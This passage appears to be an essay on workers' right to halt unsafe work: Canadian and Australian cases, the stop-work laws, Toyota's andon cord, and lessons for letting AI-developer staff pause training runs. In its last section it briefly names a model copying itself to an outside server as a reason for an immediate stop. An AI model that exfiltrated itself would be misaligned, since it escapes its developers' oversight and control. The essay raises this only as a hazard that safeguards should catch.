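Employers have won several cases by pointing to what the worker did before refusing. Anthony James, a Toronto bus driver, said the pedals and driving position of one type of bus aggravated his injuries. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Bus driver not a fan of heavy pedal*, the Toronto Transit Commission doubted his medical evidence but offered him a transfer to a division that didn't use those buses. James declined and signed up for two routes that used them, although other routes were available. On his first shift back, he refused to take over one of the buses from another driver, and the commission relieved him of duty.

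In *James v. Toronto Transit Commission* (2008), the Ontario board called James's refusal to drive certain buses an "orchestrated work refusal". It reasoned that he could not honestly have believed that his employer required him to do unsafe work, because he knew he didn't have to drive those buses. The board didn't have to decide how badly his knee hurt to reach that conclusion. An AI developer might find similar evidence if, for example, someone asked to join a rival team's project and halted it on the first day over a feature they already knew about.

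In the Midtown Meats case (2009), two workers at a ham plant refused to move to another production line, citing safety. Their supervisor concluded that they wanted to avoid a co-worker they disliked and suspended each of them for a day. OHS Insider reports that a labour arbitrator upheld the suspensions.

The clearest bad-faith halt among the decided cases happened at a seat factory in Windsor, Ontario. An employee, McNerney, pressed the emergency-stop button on a production line, saying he had seen two colleagues fighting. He missed a meeting about it the next day, and the company dismissed him. Dentons' *Employee Stopped Production Line "To Be Difficult", Not Due To Safety Issue* (2016) reports that the board found the colleagues had only been fooling around, and that McNerney was angry with one of his co-workers. He had also produced an unusual number of defective seats during the shift,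 which the board thought was probably deliberate. The defective seats helped establish his motive because they had nothing to do with safety.

Other workers lost although they seem to have cared about safety. In *Isinger v. TSI Terminal Systems* (2013), a foreman refused to work, others joined him, and the site shut down. According to *Is it a work refusal or labour relations complaint*, an article from the Ontario safety association WSPS, he complained of changed procedures and broken safety promises but did not identify a specific risk. The federal board found that the foremen wanted the employer to deal with long-running problems and were not reacting to a particular danger. In *Dowling v. Hamilton-Wentworth Detention Centre* (2012), an anonymous caller had warned of a homemade gun in the jail. Management chose a "Level 2" search, but the guards wanted a "Level 4" search. The Ontario board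 treated their action as a protest about the search.

If these workers believed in the hazards they described, they were not acting in bad faith. They lost because the right to refuse covers specific dangers, not general complaints about how an employer manages safety. Many disputes at an AI developer would resemble the one at the jail, with staff wanting a more thorough test before a release and managers satisfied with a lighter one. A developer that followed the Canadian approach would need to give those staff another way to raise their complaint. Otherwise, they would have to drop it or present it as an emergency.

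The Ontario board in 2014 upheld the dismissal of a worker at a Glencore site who kept refusing to wash a conveyor, according to OHS Insider's *OK to Fire Worker for Continuing to Refuse Work Deemed Safe*. He first objected to the dust. The employer investigated and decided that the job was safe with a respirator and the right procedures, and a government inspector agreed. The worker then said that he had neither his respirator nor the card showing which size he needed, and the company dismissed him. There was evidence that the card had been in his locker all along. Switching to a new excuse for the same halt suggests that the original concern was not the real obstacle, although new evidence can justify a new halt.

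### Refusals that succeeded

Workers can win even when their refusal looks suspicious or there turns out to be no hazard. At Lennox Industries, a worker's hands began to tremble after an argument with his supervisor, so he refused to work and asked for the plant's safety representative. The supervisor thought this was "totally ridiculous" and suspended him for two days. OHS Insider reports that an arbitrator ruled for the worker in 1999 because the supervisor should have taken the refusal seriously and followed the legal procedure.

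A worker can also lose a refusal case because the timing is suspicious. HR Insider describes an Ontario worker at Inco Metals who refused to operate a crane immediately after his supervisor had thrown him out of the lunchroom. He complained that nobody was giving hand signals, but he lost because there was nobody else on the floor to protect. Employers have good reason to investigate a refusal that follows a quarrel, and they get into trouble when they skip the investigation because of the quarrel.

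Ferrusi, a customs officer, refused work that a government safety officer then found was not dangerous. He went back to work, but his employer would not pay him for the time he had missed. In 2007 a federal labour board ordered the employer to pay him. Under the federal rule, an employee who makes an honest mistake therefore loses no wages.

In another case at the border agency, an officer gave protected documents to her lawyer during a hearing about a work refusal by her and seven colleagues. The agency investigated her for the disclosure and ordered her to attend a "learning conversation". OHS Insider's *Investigation of Employee a Reprisal for Her Work Refusal* reports that an arbitrator found the agency's response to be a reprisal because its emails showed frustration with her refusal. Giving documents to a lawyer for a hearing is much easier to defend than giving them to a reporter.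 Still, the decision limits employers' ability to retaliate for a refusal by investigating a disclosure, as a harsher employer could have done to Victor Torres over his photographs.

Evan Ansley's victory in Alberta was less complete. *Health and Safety in Canadian Workplaces*, a textbook, says that in October 2021 he refused to operate a faulty hydraulic press at a steel plant. The employer agreed that the press was unsafe and moved him to a washing station. Ansley refused that work too because he had no training on the equipment, and he turned down an offer of help from a more experienced worker. The employer sent him home unpaid and did not call him in for his next shift.

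A government safety officer rejected Ansley's complaint because he had not proved that the washing station was unsafe or that his employer had punished him. Alberta's labour board overturned the decision and told the officer to reconsider, because the law put the burden of proof on the employer. By then Ansley had lost two days' pay, his relationship with his employer was badly damaged, and nobody had decided whether the washing station was safe. A later review can correct a legal error without repairing much of the damage that other employees will notice.

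### How much evidence a worker needs

Canadian arbitrators used to apply the maxim "work now, grieve later", under which an employee had to obey an order first and complain afterwards. According to Hilgert's *Hazard or Hardship* (2013), the first published Canadian decision to make an exception for unsafe work came in 1963. A leading case from 1974 concerned a steelworker who had refused to knock down overhead debris with a poker after a falling brick struck his partner's arm. The arbitrator accepted the refusal, although the foreman had consistently used the same method. But Hilgert notes that the employer in such cases generally had to prove only that the worker had disobeyed, and the worker then had to justify it.

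In two cases six years apart, the US Supreme Court considered how much evidence of danger a worker needs to refuse work. *Gateway Coal v. United Mine Workers* (1974) began when the air flow in a Pennsylvania mine fell far below normal but foremen recorded normal readings. When the company let two of the foremen return, miners went on strike because they thought working under them was dangerous. Their union's contract required disputes to go to arbitration. Under a federal statute, stopping work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" is not a strike, and a lower court had held that an honest belief in the danger was enough. The Supreme Court disagreed and required "ascertainable, objective evidence" of the danger.

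In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), two maintenance workers at an Ohio appliance factory refused to do work that required stepping onto a wire screen high above the factory floor. A colleague had recently fallen through the screen and died. The company sent the two workers home without pay for the rest of the shift and reprimanded them. The US Supreme Court unanimously upheld a regulation that protects workers who refuse in good faith, if a reasonable person would see a real danger of death or serious injury and there is too little time to use normal channels. The Court added that workers who rely on the regulation risk discipline if a court later finds they acted unreasonably or in bad faith.

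The two decisions rest on different laws, so they don't directly conflict. They also overlap in practice, because a colleague's death is objective evidence by any standard. But the *Whirlpool* regulation might protect someone who has a reasonable fear and little objective evidence, while the *Gateway Coal* test would not.

The amount of work stopped could justify the difference, since the miners shut down a mine and the two maintenance workers declined one task. An AI halt resembles the miners' strike in its effects, which is a reason to require objective evidence. But the first signs of trouble in a model are often ambiguous, and a person who must collect proof before acting may act too late. A developer could let anyone with a reasonable fear start a short halt, and require objective evidence, such as logs or test results, to extend it.

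### How often workers misuse the right

When Canadian governments expanded the right to refuse, some people worried that unions would use it to put pressure on employers. Hebdon and Hyatt (1998), in *The Effects of Industrial Relations Factors on Health and Safety Conflict*, looked for signs of this in 10,193 bargaining units (groups of workers covered by one union contract) in Ontario in 1988. They matched records of refusals and safety complaints with the dates of contract negotiations, deadlocks and formal grievances. If workers were using refusals to gain leverage, refusals should have clustered around negotiations and other disputes.

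Refusals and complaints were more common where relations between workers and managers were more hostile, but Hebdon and Hyatt found little evidence of concerted harassment. The link with hostility may reflect bad faith, but it could also arise because managers who get on badly with their workers neglect safety or ignore informal warnings until somebody makes a formal one.

This is the best evidence that organised abuse was rare, but it covers only unionised workplaces in one province in one year. Comparing refusals with bargaining dates would also miss a private grudge like McNerney's. The evidence may not apply to AI developers, whose staff rarely bargain collectively but do compete for computing power and credit.

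*When Can an Employee Refuse Unsafe Work and Expect to Be Protected* (Harcourt and Harcourt, 2000) adds to the evidence that the protection was too weak. It examined 272 Canadian decisions about employees disciplined for refusing work they called unsafe. It found that employees had to meet many rigid conditions to qualify for protection, and it argues that the boards and arbitrators put management's authority ahead of the right to refuse. The sample can't show how risky an ordinary refusal was, because employers don't punish most clear refusals and many disputes settle before reaching a tribunal. But a worker deciding whether to refuse would probably hear about the cases that went badly.

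King, Lewchuk and colleagues (2019), in *Making worker voice a reality under the Internal Responsibility System*, studied reprisals in Ontario through interviews with 25 people and case files from the labour board. They also cite a 2012 study by Lewchuk, based on 3,280 survey responses, which found that workers with insecure jobs were the most reluctant to report hazards. King and colleagues recruited partly through labour organisations and a government office that advises workers, so their interviews are weak evidence of how common reprisals are. The survey is better evidence of a chilling effect. It suggests that a written promise of immunity will do least for people on short contracts, and an AI developer that gives contractors the right to halt work should expect them to use it less than permanent staff do.

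### The arithmetic of wrongful penalties

Punishment is harder to get right when abuse is rare. Suppose an AI developer has 200 halts over several years, and 4 of them are in bad faith. If a review catches 3 of the 4 but also wrongly condemns 5% of the 196 people who halted honestly, the company would punish about 13 people, and about 10 of them would be innocent.

The developer could demand stronger proof, as under the wilful-abuse standard. Suppose it then catches only 2 of the 4 while wrongly condemning 0.5% of the honest people, or about one person.

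| Standard of proof | Bad-faith people punished | Honest people punished | Share of punished people who acted in bad faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 3 of 4 | About 10 of 196 | 23% |
| Stricter | 2 of 4 | About 1 of 196 | 67% |

The stricter standard spares about nine honest people but lets one more dishonest person go. Punishing that person would not recover the money the company lost to the halt. The main harm is weaker deterrence, because somebody planning a bad-faith halt now has a 50% chance of being caught instead of 75%.

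The company can make up for a lower chance of detection with a heavier penalty. If a bad-faith halt is worth $50,000 to the employee, the penalty has to exceed about $67,000 when the chance of detection is 75%, and $100,000 when it is 50%. If the error rates above also apply to honest halts that prove mistaken, being wrong costs an honest employee about $3,300 on average under the looser standard and $500 under the stricter one. With a $50,000 reward for being right, the employee would halt when the chance of being right is at least about 6% under the looser standard and 1% under the stricter one, which matches the company's threshold in the earlier example.

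The true error rate would probably be higher for mistaken halts than for honest halts as a whole, because reviewers rarely suspect someone who has just found a real hazard. A heavier penalty also does more harm to the one honest person who still receives it.

These results depend on bad faith being rare. If 100 of the 200 halts were dishonest, the looser review would catch 75 people and wrongly condemn 5, while the stricter one would catch 50 and wrongly condemn about one person in every 400 halts. Some managers might then reasonably prefer the looser standard.

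Managers could also easily misjudge which situation they are in. In the original example, the looser review produces about 13 findings of bad faith when there were only 4 cases. A company that trusted those findings would believe abuse was about three times as common as it was, and might tighten the rules in response.

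## Safety stoppages in Australian construction disputes

Australia changed its law after a royal commission, an official inquiry that can compel people to give evidence, concluded that bad-faith safety halts were common in construction. Terence Cole, the former judge who led it, found in 2003 that the misuse of "non-existent occupational health and safety issues for industrial purposes" was widespread on building sites. "Industrial" here refers to disputes between unions and employers. Cole argued that the practice trivialised genuine safety concerns.

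### The evidence behind the Cole findings

A Senate committee examined these claims while considering the government's bill to act on them. The safety chapter of its report, *Chapter 6* (Parliament of Australia, 2004), records evidence from both sides, although most of the committee opposed the bill.

The Master Builders Association in Queensland told the senators that crews on large city-centre projects stopped for 48 hours over minor, easily fixed problems and refused to work in safe areas while others cleaned up. It also complained that crews commonly walked off when someone died on another site anywhere in the state. The union's declared policy was for crews to stay on site during the safety checks that followed a death. The association is an interested party, and the committee's quotations from it include no sites or dates.

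Cole's commission closely examined City Link, a Melbourne road project with long tunnels. Cole criticised a safety representative from the electricians' union, the CEPU, for going too far. According to the union, the tunnels were dusty, badly lit and poorly drained, and workers had to complain for two months before they got an evacuation system. ABB, the subcontractor that employed the representative, agreed that the main contractor, Transfield, had been far too slow to fix real hazards. Transfield was also fined for two safety breaches, one that killed a worker and one that seriously injured another.

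That is good evidence that the site was dangerous, though ABB may have wanted to blame Transfield for delays. It doesn't prove that every stoppage was honest, because a false alarm is easier to believe at a dangerous site.

Cole also criticised unions for "placing" their safety representatives on particular sites, which he saw as a way to increase union control. The CEPU replied that it placed representatives because employers blacklisted them. It said the City Link representative was the only ABB employee who did not move to the company's next project. Both explanations fit the placements, so a reviewer would need to know what happened to representatives the union had not placed.

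### The unions' reply

Unions pointed first to the number of deaths. In 2001–02, construction had nine compensated deaths per 100,000 employees, compared with four across all industries. A more dangerous industry should have more legitimate halts, including more that prove mistaken, so a large number of stoppages is weak evidence of abuse.

The Queensland secretary of the main construction union, the CFMEU, denied using bogus safety disputes and accused the Master Builders of lobbying for weaker rules on falls, under which house builders had to provide protection only above 3 metres, while other industries had to provide it above 2.4 metres. The accusation may be relevant to the employers' priorities, but it is not a response to the claim about 48-hour stoppages.

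The committee's majority thought it "inconceivable that unions would risk the health and safety of their members". This doesn't answer the accusation that unions raise false alarms, which cost the employer money without putting anyone in danger. Union officials also have not always respected safety rules. The federal workplace regulator's *CFMEU penalties for failing to comply with OHS requirements increased* (Fair Work Ombudsman, 2024) describes an appeal in which judges raised the penalties for the union and an official who had ignored a site's safety requirements.

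Critics also objected to what Cole's commission chose to examine. Surplus Value's *FRAMEWORKS FOR FEAR*, a history sympathetic to the unions, notes that safety took up one of the final report's 23 volumes. Only one of the 88 types of misconduct Cole listed concerned employers failing to follow safety procedures. In Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 2* (2004), the Senate majority went further and accused the government of using a royal commissioner to give a political process "a semblance of judicial impartiality".

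Even a fair inquiry into union misconduct would hear about many disputed stoppages and few uneventful ones, so it would tend to overestimate how common abuse was. The committee's safety chapter contains no independent study like Hebdon and Hyatt's of work refusals in Ontario, so "rife" was Cole's judgement rather than a measured rate.

### The Heydon commission

A second royal commission, under the former High Court judge Dyson Heydon, reported in December 2015. It covered union corruption generally and dealt with safety mainly through union officials' legal right to enter building sites. Heydon wrote that officials used this right "as a means to apply industrial pressure and control worksites", according to *The Trade Union Royal Commission*, an article in Solidarity, a socialist magazine that was hostile to the inquiry. An employers' representative quoted in The Canberra Times' *Trade unions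 royal commission refers Canberra officials for investigation* also said that officials had "cynically used" loopholes in the entry laws to disrupt sites.

Heydon said admissions, documents, court decisions or well-corroborated testimony had established almost all the underlying facts. The New Daily's *Unions probe needs to deliver more answers* (2015) described the commission's report as leaving an impression of "not quite nailing things down". A speaker in Canberra's local legislature, recorded in ACT Hansard (2016), noted that the commission itself had said no burden of proof applied to its work. The commission's findings therefore carry less weight than a court's verdict.

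Heydon recommended higher fines for misusing the right of entry but did not propose abolishing it, according to Red Flag's *Royal commission proposes major attack despite its weak findings*. His findings support the claim that some officials used safety as a pretext. They are less informative about how often workers did so, because an official can enter a site without stopping any work.

### The reversed burden of proof

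Cole recommended that workers who stopped work over safety have to prove they had good reason, arguing that they know whether a safety issue is justified. The government included this in its 2003 bill, which also set fines of up to $22,000 for individuals and $110,000 for companies that accepted or made certain payments for time lost to a safety stoppage. Even the Master Builders thought part of the wording would cause more disputes.

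That bill never became law, but Parliament reversed the burden of proof in the *Building and Construction Industry Improvement Act 2005* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2005). The Act restricted strikes and other "industrial action" in construction, with an exception for workers who had a reasonable concern about an imminent risk to their health or safety. Workers who relied on the exception had to prove that it applied. In ACT Hansard (2005), a speaker objected that a young worker on his third day would have to prove he was at risk, while his employer would not have to prove that the site was safe.

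Suppose this young worker sees earth falling from the side of a trench and climbs out. The foreman has the trench propped up within the hour, and nobody takes a photograph. Months later, the worker tells a court that the wall was crumbling, and the foreman says it was sound. The judge finds them equally believable, so the worker wins if the regulator has to disprove his concern and loses if he has to prove it, even though his honesty and the danger were the same either way.

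Putting the burden of proof on workers could have a large effect. Suppose 100 honest workers' stoppages end up in court, and the evidence clearly supports 60 of the workers, wrongly points against 10 and is evenly balanced for the other 30. Ten would lose if the regulator had the burden of proof, and 40 would lose if the workers had it. If losing costs a worker $5,000, the average cost of an honest stoppage that reaches court would rise from $500 to $2,000.

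Reversing the burden also catches more dishonest workers. If the evidence is evenly balanced for 30 in every 100 of them too, another 30 will lose. But if nine in ten workers in court are honest, the change penalises nine more honest workers for every additional dishonest one. The change would be easier to defend if most stoppages were in bad faith, which is why Cole's claim about how common bad-faith stoppages were mattered so much.

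Cole was right that workers know what they believed, but the employer controls the site, can repair the hazard and usually keeps the records. An AI developer's managers would have a similar advantage over an employee who halted a training run and then lost access to its logs.

The courts softened the rule somewhat by interpreting "reasonable concern" generously. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Building and Construction Commissioner v Construction, Forestry, Mining and Energy Union* (2009), Justice Gilmour explained that workers did not have to show that a real risk had existed. Their concern only had to be reasonable at the time and last as long as the stoppage. It could come from something a union official had told them, but an official's word alone did not make it reasonable. Gilmour found no evidence of an imminent risk and ordered the action to stop.

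A Labor government abolished the building-industry regulator in 2012. A later government restored it through a 2016 Act, which contained a similar safety exception. In a case under that Act, Justice Rangiah said that those relying on the exception had to produce "some evidence" of a reasonable concern.

### The school site stoppages

The Federal Court of Australia's *Fair Work Ombudsman v Construction, Forestry, Maritime, Mining and Energy Union* (2023) describes a disputed safety halt in unusual detail. In July 2020, about 130 people were working for subcontractors on a new secondary school in Brisbane. Some of these workers had elected health and safety representatives, who one morning found scaffolding in the way of a fire hydrant. Some of the representatives also suspected that the hydrant's water pressure was low.

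Dean Mattas, the union's delegate on the site, called a project manager, Phillip Millan, who said he would be there in 30 to 45 minutes. Mattas said they would wait ten minutes. When nobody came, he and the representatives stopped the whole site. A plumber soon found that the hydrant worked, and the main contractor, Broad Construction, agreed that morning to clear the access, but work did not resume until noon the next day. One representative kept his group out because some first-aid certificates had expired.

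Millan reacted by swearing at the representatives and threatening to have one of them removed from the role. A doctor later diagnosed that representative with a psychological condition. Broad did nothing about Millan, and from 27 July to 4 August the representatives stopped work on seven days because he was still on site. A union organiser, Andrew Blakeley, told managers that nobody would return until Millan left.

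The regulator accepted that the representatives were sincere, so Rangiah had to decide only whether their concerns were reasonable. He ruled that they were not. A fire was unlikely, and firefighters could still have reached the hydrant. He called Millan's behaviour "disgraceful" and Broad's inaction "indefensible", but found that Millan had abused the representatives and rarely dealt with the other workers. The representatives could have sought an official order against the bullying or served Broad with a formal notice to fix the problem.

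Rangiah also found that Mattas, Blakeley and the union had broken a separate ban on coercion by trying to force Millan off the site. Someone can therefore sincerely believe in a hazard and still use a halt to pressure others. The same could happen at an AI developer if one faction halted a project partly because it distrusted the project's leader. Asking only whether the faction believed in the danger would miss the coercion.

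The workers who obeyed the representatives also needed protection. Rangiah ruled that workers must obey a stop-work direction from a properly elected representative, even if the representative's concern later proves unreasonable, so those who did had done nothing unlawful. But Mattas had claimed to represent the entire site. Seven subcontractors had never agreed to that, and their workers had no other valid representative. Those workers had taken unlawful industrial action, although they could not have been expected to know that Mattas did not validly represent them. The safety exception did not cover them because they had stopped on his instructions and there was no evidence that they had safety concerns of their own.

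The regulator sued only the union and the two men, but a worker who read the judgment might hesitate to obey the next order to stop work. An AI developer's immunity rule should therefore cover the engineer who shuts down a run on a colleague's order as well as the colleague who gives it.

Regulators did not win every such case. CFMEU NSW describes a Newcastle dispute in which workers protested because John Holland, a large builder, would not let them wear shorts and short sleeves in hot weather. An appeal court overturned a finding that a union organiser had coerced the company, because the regulator had not proved that the workers took industrial action.

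### Repeal and its effects

The regulator's cases passed to the Fair Work Ombudsman in December 2022, and in February 2023 Parliament repealed the special building-industry rules on unlawful industrial action and coercion. General employment law still protects safety stoppages. A 2024 order by the Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal, exempts workers who have a reasonable concern about an imminent risk, unless they unreasonably refuse other safe work.

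It is hard to tell whether the stricter laws made building sites more or less safe. The World Socialist Web Site (2025), a strongly anti-employer outlet, reported 82 construction deaths in two years, or about 41 a year. That is close to the 39 compensated deaths in 2001–02, but the older figure leaves out independent contractors, and the industry has grown considerably since. The death rate was also falling before the 2005 Act. Contested safety halts continued despite the threat of penalties, as in the stoppages at the school.

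### Elected representatives and disqualification

Australia also addresses misuse more narrowly, by restricting who can direct others to stop work and when. The model Work Health and Safety Act, finalised in 2011, is the basis for the law in every state except Victoria. Workers can stop their own work, but only an elected health and safety representative can direct others in the group to stop. The representative must have completed training and have a reasonable concern about a serious risk from an immediate or imminent hazard. They must also consult the employer first, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

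Representatives who act in good faith are not personally liable for what they do in the role. But a court or tribunal can disqualify a representative who has used their powers for an improper purpose. It can also disqualify one who has used or disclosed information from the role for a purpose unrelated to it, which covers some leaks.

Disqualification, like Canada's penalty for wilful abuse, requires more than a mistake by the representative. Unlike the Canadian penalty, it removes the representative's power to stop work, but they can keep their job. An AI developer could copy this by withdrawing a person's right to halt work if an independent review finds that they misused it. This would prevent repeated abuse and frighten honest staff less than dismissal, although it might not deter someone who needs to halt a rival's project only once.

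Nobody appears to publish a count of disqualifications, so it is unclear how well the remedy works. Employers may have little reason to seek disqualification when they can challenge the halt itself. In Queensland they can take a dispute over a stop-work direction to the state's industrial commission, which can settle it without deciding whether the representative should lose the role. Managers can also threaten representatives with disqualification, as Millan did.

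### Queensland since 2024

Queensland has changed its stop-work rules twice since the school dispute. A 2024 amendment required representatives to send a written notice to the business, which then had to tell its workers to stop. A new state government reversed this in November 2024. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, representatives can now issue notices only to workers in their own group.

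The notices must still be in writing. Representatives have to display them on site and give the business a copy, according to NGIQ's *Important changes for Queensland’s health and safety representatives*, a trade association guide. On the official form, Workplace Health and Safety Queensland's *Cease work notice* (2024), representatives state the legal ground for the halt and confirm that they have done the training. This causes some delay but gives later reviewers a record written at the time of the halt.

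The new government also cancelled a plan to let representatives take photographs, videos and measurements at work. Without such records, it is harder for them to prove later that a concern was reasonable, especially if the employer fixes the hazard quickly. A photograph would have given the worker in the trench example a much better chance of proving this.

The federal government placed the CFMEU's construction division under an outside administrator in 2024 after allegations of corruption, bullying and links to criminal gangs, and about 270 officials had to stand down. The High Court upheld the takeover in June 2025 (Johnson, 2025).

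Queensland then opened its own inquiry into the union, with public hearings from October 2025. In a May 2026 transcript from the Commission of Inquiry into the CFMEU (2026), a lawyer for the inquiry set out a theory that the union had gained influence over the state's safety regulator from about 2016 and used it to "weaponise purported safety complaints". If that is right, sending a disputed halt to the regulator for outside review would have given little protection, because the union had influence there too.

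The inquiry has also heard evidence that shallow puddles stopped construction work, according to The Queenslander's *Union demanded barbecues every Friday for workers* (2026). The depth of the puddles is weak evidence that safety was a pretext, because someone could slip in a shallow puddle or there could be a live cable nearby.

The inquiry's commissioner, Stuart Wood, released an interim report in November 2026 after hearing more than 80 witnesses. According to The Queenslander's *CFMEU probe findings delivered early amid ‘urgent’ need* (2026), he found extensive misconduct by the CFMEU and recommended a new industry code and a regulator. He also blamed a state policy on site conditions for raising project costs and emboldening the union in a turf war with a rival. Within a week, the state government announced the code and a body to enforce it (The Queenslander, *‘Line in sand’ for construction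 industry after probe*, 2026). Wood's final report is due in December 2027.

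## Toyota's line-stop cord

Canadian and Australian law treats a safety stoppage as an unusual event that may end in a hearing. Toyota expects workers at a single plant to raise problems hundreds or even thousands of times a day, and it organises the work so that most of these alerts disrupt production very little. Workers raise them by pulling the andon cord, which hangs along the assembly line. According to Gardner Business Media's *Toyota Swaps Factory Andon Cord for Wireless Buttons*, Toyota has begun replacing the cords with buttons that are easier to move.

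The cord mainly protects the quality of the cars. Workers typically pull it because a part is badly fitted, and nobody is in danger while a colleague comes to look at the part.

### From the pull to the restart

When a worker pulls the cord, the workstation's number lights up on an overhead board and a tune plays. According to a 1992 Toyota booklet quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), the line keeps moving while a supervisor rushes to the station to help correct the problem. If they can't fix it, the line stops at the next "fixed position", where every worker has just finished a complete job. The delay gives the supervisor time to help and keeps the stations in step if the line does stop.

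At NUMMI, a California plant that Toyota ran as a joint venture with General Motors (GM), the team leader had about 60 seconds to respond before the line stopped (Adler, Goldoftas and Levine, 1997, *Stability and Change at NUMMI*). Teams had only four to six workers, so the leader was always nearby. If the leader solved the problem in time, or saw that someone could fix it later away from the line, a second pull of the cord cancelled the stop. Cancelling the stop avoids having to restart the line and bring it back into step (Lean Blog, 2026).

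Many descriptions of the cord leave out the delay between a pull and a stop. Toyota UK's *Andon* states that a pull "automatically halts production", but when a reader questioned this, the company replied that the line stops only if nobody resolves the issue in time. An unanswered pull therefore stops the line, whereas work continues if an engineer emails a concern to a busy manager who never replies.

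After a stop, staff are supposed to find the cause and deal with it before resuming work. Toyota's trainers taught them to keep asking "why?" until they found the root cause, a method known as the "five whys". Toyota also analyses how often alerts occur and what they concern, so a pull that the team leader settles in 20 seconds can still help change how the factory builds the car.

### How often workers pull the cord

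Workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, according to the BBC report *The triumph of lean production* (Schifferes, 2007). That is about 400 pulls a day over a five-day week. Gemba Academy, a training company, cites a higher figure from the plant's own virtual tour, 5,000 pulls a day in a factory building 2,000 vehicles a day. The lower figure would mean one pull for every five vehicles and the higher one two or three per vehicle. The two sources may have counted different things, such as pulls on one line and pulls across the whole plant.

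The best-documented count of cord pulls comes from NUMMI. Gary Convis, who ran manufacturing there, told Adler (1992), in *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'*, that workers on the final assembly line pulled the cord about 100 times a day and that the line was stopped for about 30 minutes per shift. That is roughly 6% of an eight-hour shift, or the time to build 30 cars at one a minute. With two shifts a day, the stoppages averaged about 36 seconds per pull.

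Convis said that many pulls did not stop the line, and Lean Blog says most did not, but neither gives a percentage. The average stop at NUMMI lasted three minutes if a fifth of the pulls stopped the line, or a little over one minute if half did.

### General Motors before and after NUMMI

GM ran the same factory, in Fremont, until 1982 and did not let workers stop the line. *NUMMI* (inks, 2018) quotes a transcript of the radio programme This American Life, which traced the rule to a belief that workers would stop the line constantly to sit and play cards. Cars with missing or wrongly fitted parts continued down the line and piled up outside for repair.

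Fremont's record gave managers some reason to expect abuse. Adler reports that about a quarter of the workforce was absent on a typical day and more than 700 formal complaints were unresolved when the plant closed. NUMMI then rehired most of the same workers. Kan Higashi, its second president, recalled "heavy arguments" about whether to install the cord: "We wondered if workers would pull it just to get a rest."

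John Shook, who helped Toyota train NUMMI's staff, remembers this differently. In *How to Change a Culture*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, he writes that Toyota never doubted it would install the cord, and that the objections came from GM. When GM managers asked whether Toyota really meant to give these workers the right to stop the line, Toyota replied that it would give them "the obligation to stop it".

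NUMMI's results suggest that workers did not widely abuse the cord. Within two years it was the most productive car assembly plant in the United States, even with half an hour of stoppages per shift. Absenteeism fell to between 2% and 3%. The workers also had more reason than before to want a rest, since NUMMI's jobs kept them busy for about 57 seconds of every minute, compared with 45 at GM's Fremont plant.

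But the cord was only one of many changes. The workers had recently lost their jobs, and their new contract promised that NUMMI would cut managers' pay before it laid anyone off, so they had good reason to make the plant succeed. Labor Notes, a magazine for union activists, dismisses most of the usual story of NUMMI's turnaround as myth. NUMMI is good evidence that a workforce with a bad reputation can have a stop cord without ruining production, but weaker evidence that the cord would work without job security.

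Managers at NUMMI also discouraged pulls at times. Bob Silva, a team leader from the union's opposition faction, told Adler that group leaders, one level above him, would run over and pull the cord again to keep the line moving, and that some left without asking what was wrong. Silva guessed that senior managers were tracking who caused the downtime and pressuring the group leaders. Adler's later interviews suggested that the problem was temporary.

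Convis treated the gradual fall in pulls and stoppages as a measure of improving quality. Pulls would also have fallen if workers had given up on pulling the cord, so a manager would have needed to check whether defects were falling too. According to Gemba Academy, Taiichi Ohno, one of the creators of Toyota's production system, held that a line that never stopped was either extremely good or extremely bad.

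By contrast, workers at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, had a cord but pulled it only twice a week. A new factory probably had more problems than that, and Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007) blames fear and mistrust for the low number.

Shook saw another stop device go unused in 1995, at a big American carmaker's plant near Detroit. A worker fitted the wrong part and noticed only after the car had moved on. He could have walked about 30 paces to a red button, but he did nothing. The button would have shut down the entire line at once and brought a supervisor, who Shook thought would have been displeased. Toyota's cord would have let the worker call for help first and stop the line only if the help failed.

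### Why a mistaken pull does little harm

If a worker pulls the cord because a bolt seems loose and the team leader finds it tight, the leader has lost a minute and the line has not stopped. A worker who pulls the cord to get a rest gains almost nothing, because the leader arrives within seconds and asks to see the fault. A worker who keeps reporting the same tight bolt probably needs training or a better way to check it. Either is cheap to provide, so Toyota rarely has to decide whether such a worker is honest.

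The obligation to pull also changes the worker's incentives. In the earlier model, an employee loses F if a halt proves mistaken and gains G if it proves right. Now suppose the employee also loses S by staying silent about a hazard that proves real. Halting is then worthwhile when p × G − (1 − p) × F is greater than −p × S, or

p > F / (F + G + S).

Someone who reports a loose bolt gets little credit, so let G be zero. If the embarrassment of a needless pull is as bad for the worker as losing $10, and the trouble with the boss for letting a real fault through is as bad as losing $990, the threshold is 1%. An employer can therefore encourage warnings without large rewards, provided that workers lose very little by being wrong. But S deters silence only if the employer can find out who noticed the fault and said nothing. A car factory can often trace a bad part to one workstation, but an AI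 developer would find it much harder to show that an engineer had read a worrying log entry and ignored it.

Toyota's tolerance of mistakes also has limits. Trainees from NUMMI admired how staff at its model plant in Japan looked for causes instead of culprits, but Shook adds that people who repeated the same mistake would be "called out — loud and clear". That criticism was for poor work, not for pulling the cord, and an AI developer could make the same distinction. An engineer who halts a run after spotting their own error should not be punished for the halt, even if managers later have to address a pattern of errors.

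### Staged stops for a training run

Checkpoints could serve as the fixed position in a training run. An engineer would raise an alert while the run continued, and a reviewer on call would have until the next checkpoint to examine it. Many alerts would never lead to a pause, but if the reviewer hadn't resolved the concern by the checkpoint, the run would save its state and pause. Senior staff would have to approve a longer halt, as in Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal.

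This would help most with nuisance halts. Suppose an engineer repeats the same concern every day for 30 days. At the Llama prices used earlier, 30 one-hour halts, each followed by an hour to restart, would cost about $8.6 million. If each was only an alert, and a reviewer took 15 minutes to compare it with the previous day's, the reviewer would spend seven and a half hours on them over the month. The company could let the engineer keep raising alerts without deciding whether the engineer was sincere. If the engineer produced new evidence on the thirtieth day, the reviewer would still see it.

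Letting the run continue to the next checkpoint is safe only if the hazard won't cause harm before then. A loose seatbelt does no harm in the next 60 seconds, but a model copying itself to an outside server might do a great deal of harm before the next save. Engineers would therefore need a way to stop a run immediately, but someone acting in bad faith could misuse it by calling every concern urgent. Reviewers could at least check the claim of urgency against the evidence the engineer had at the time.

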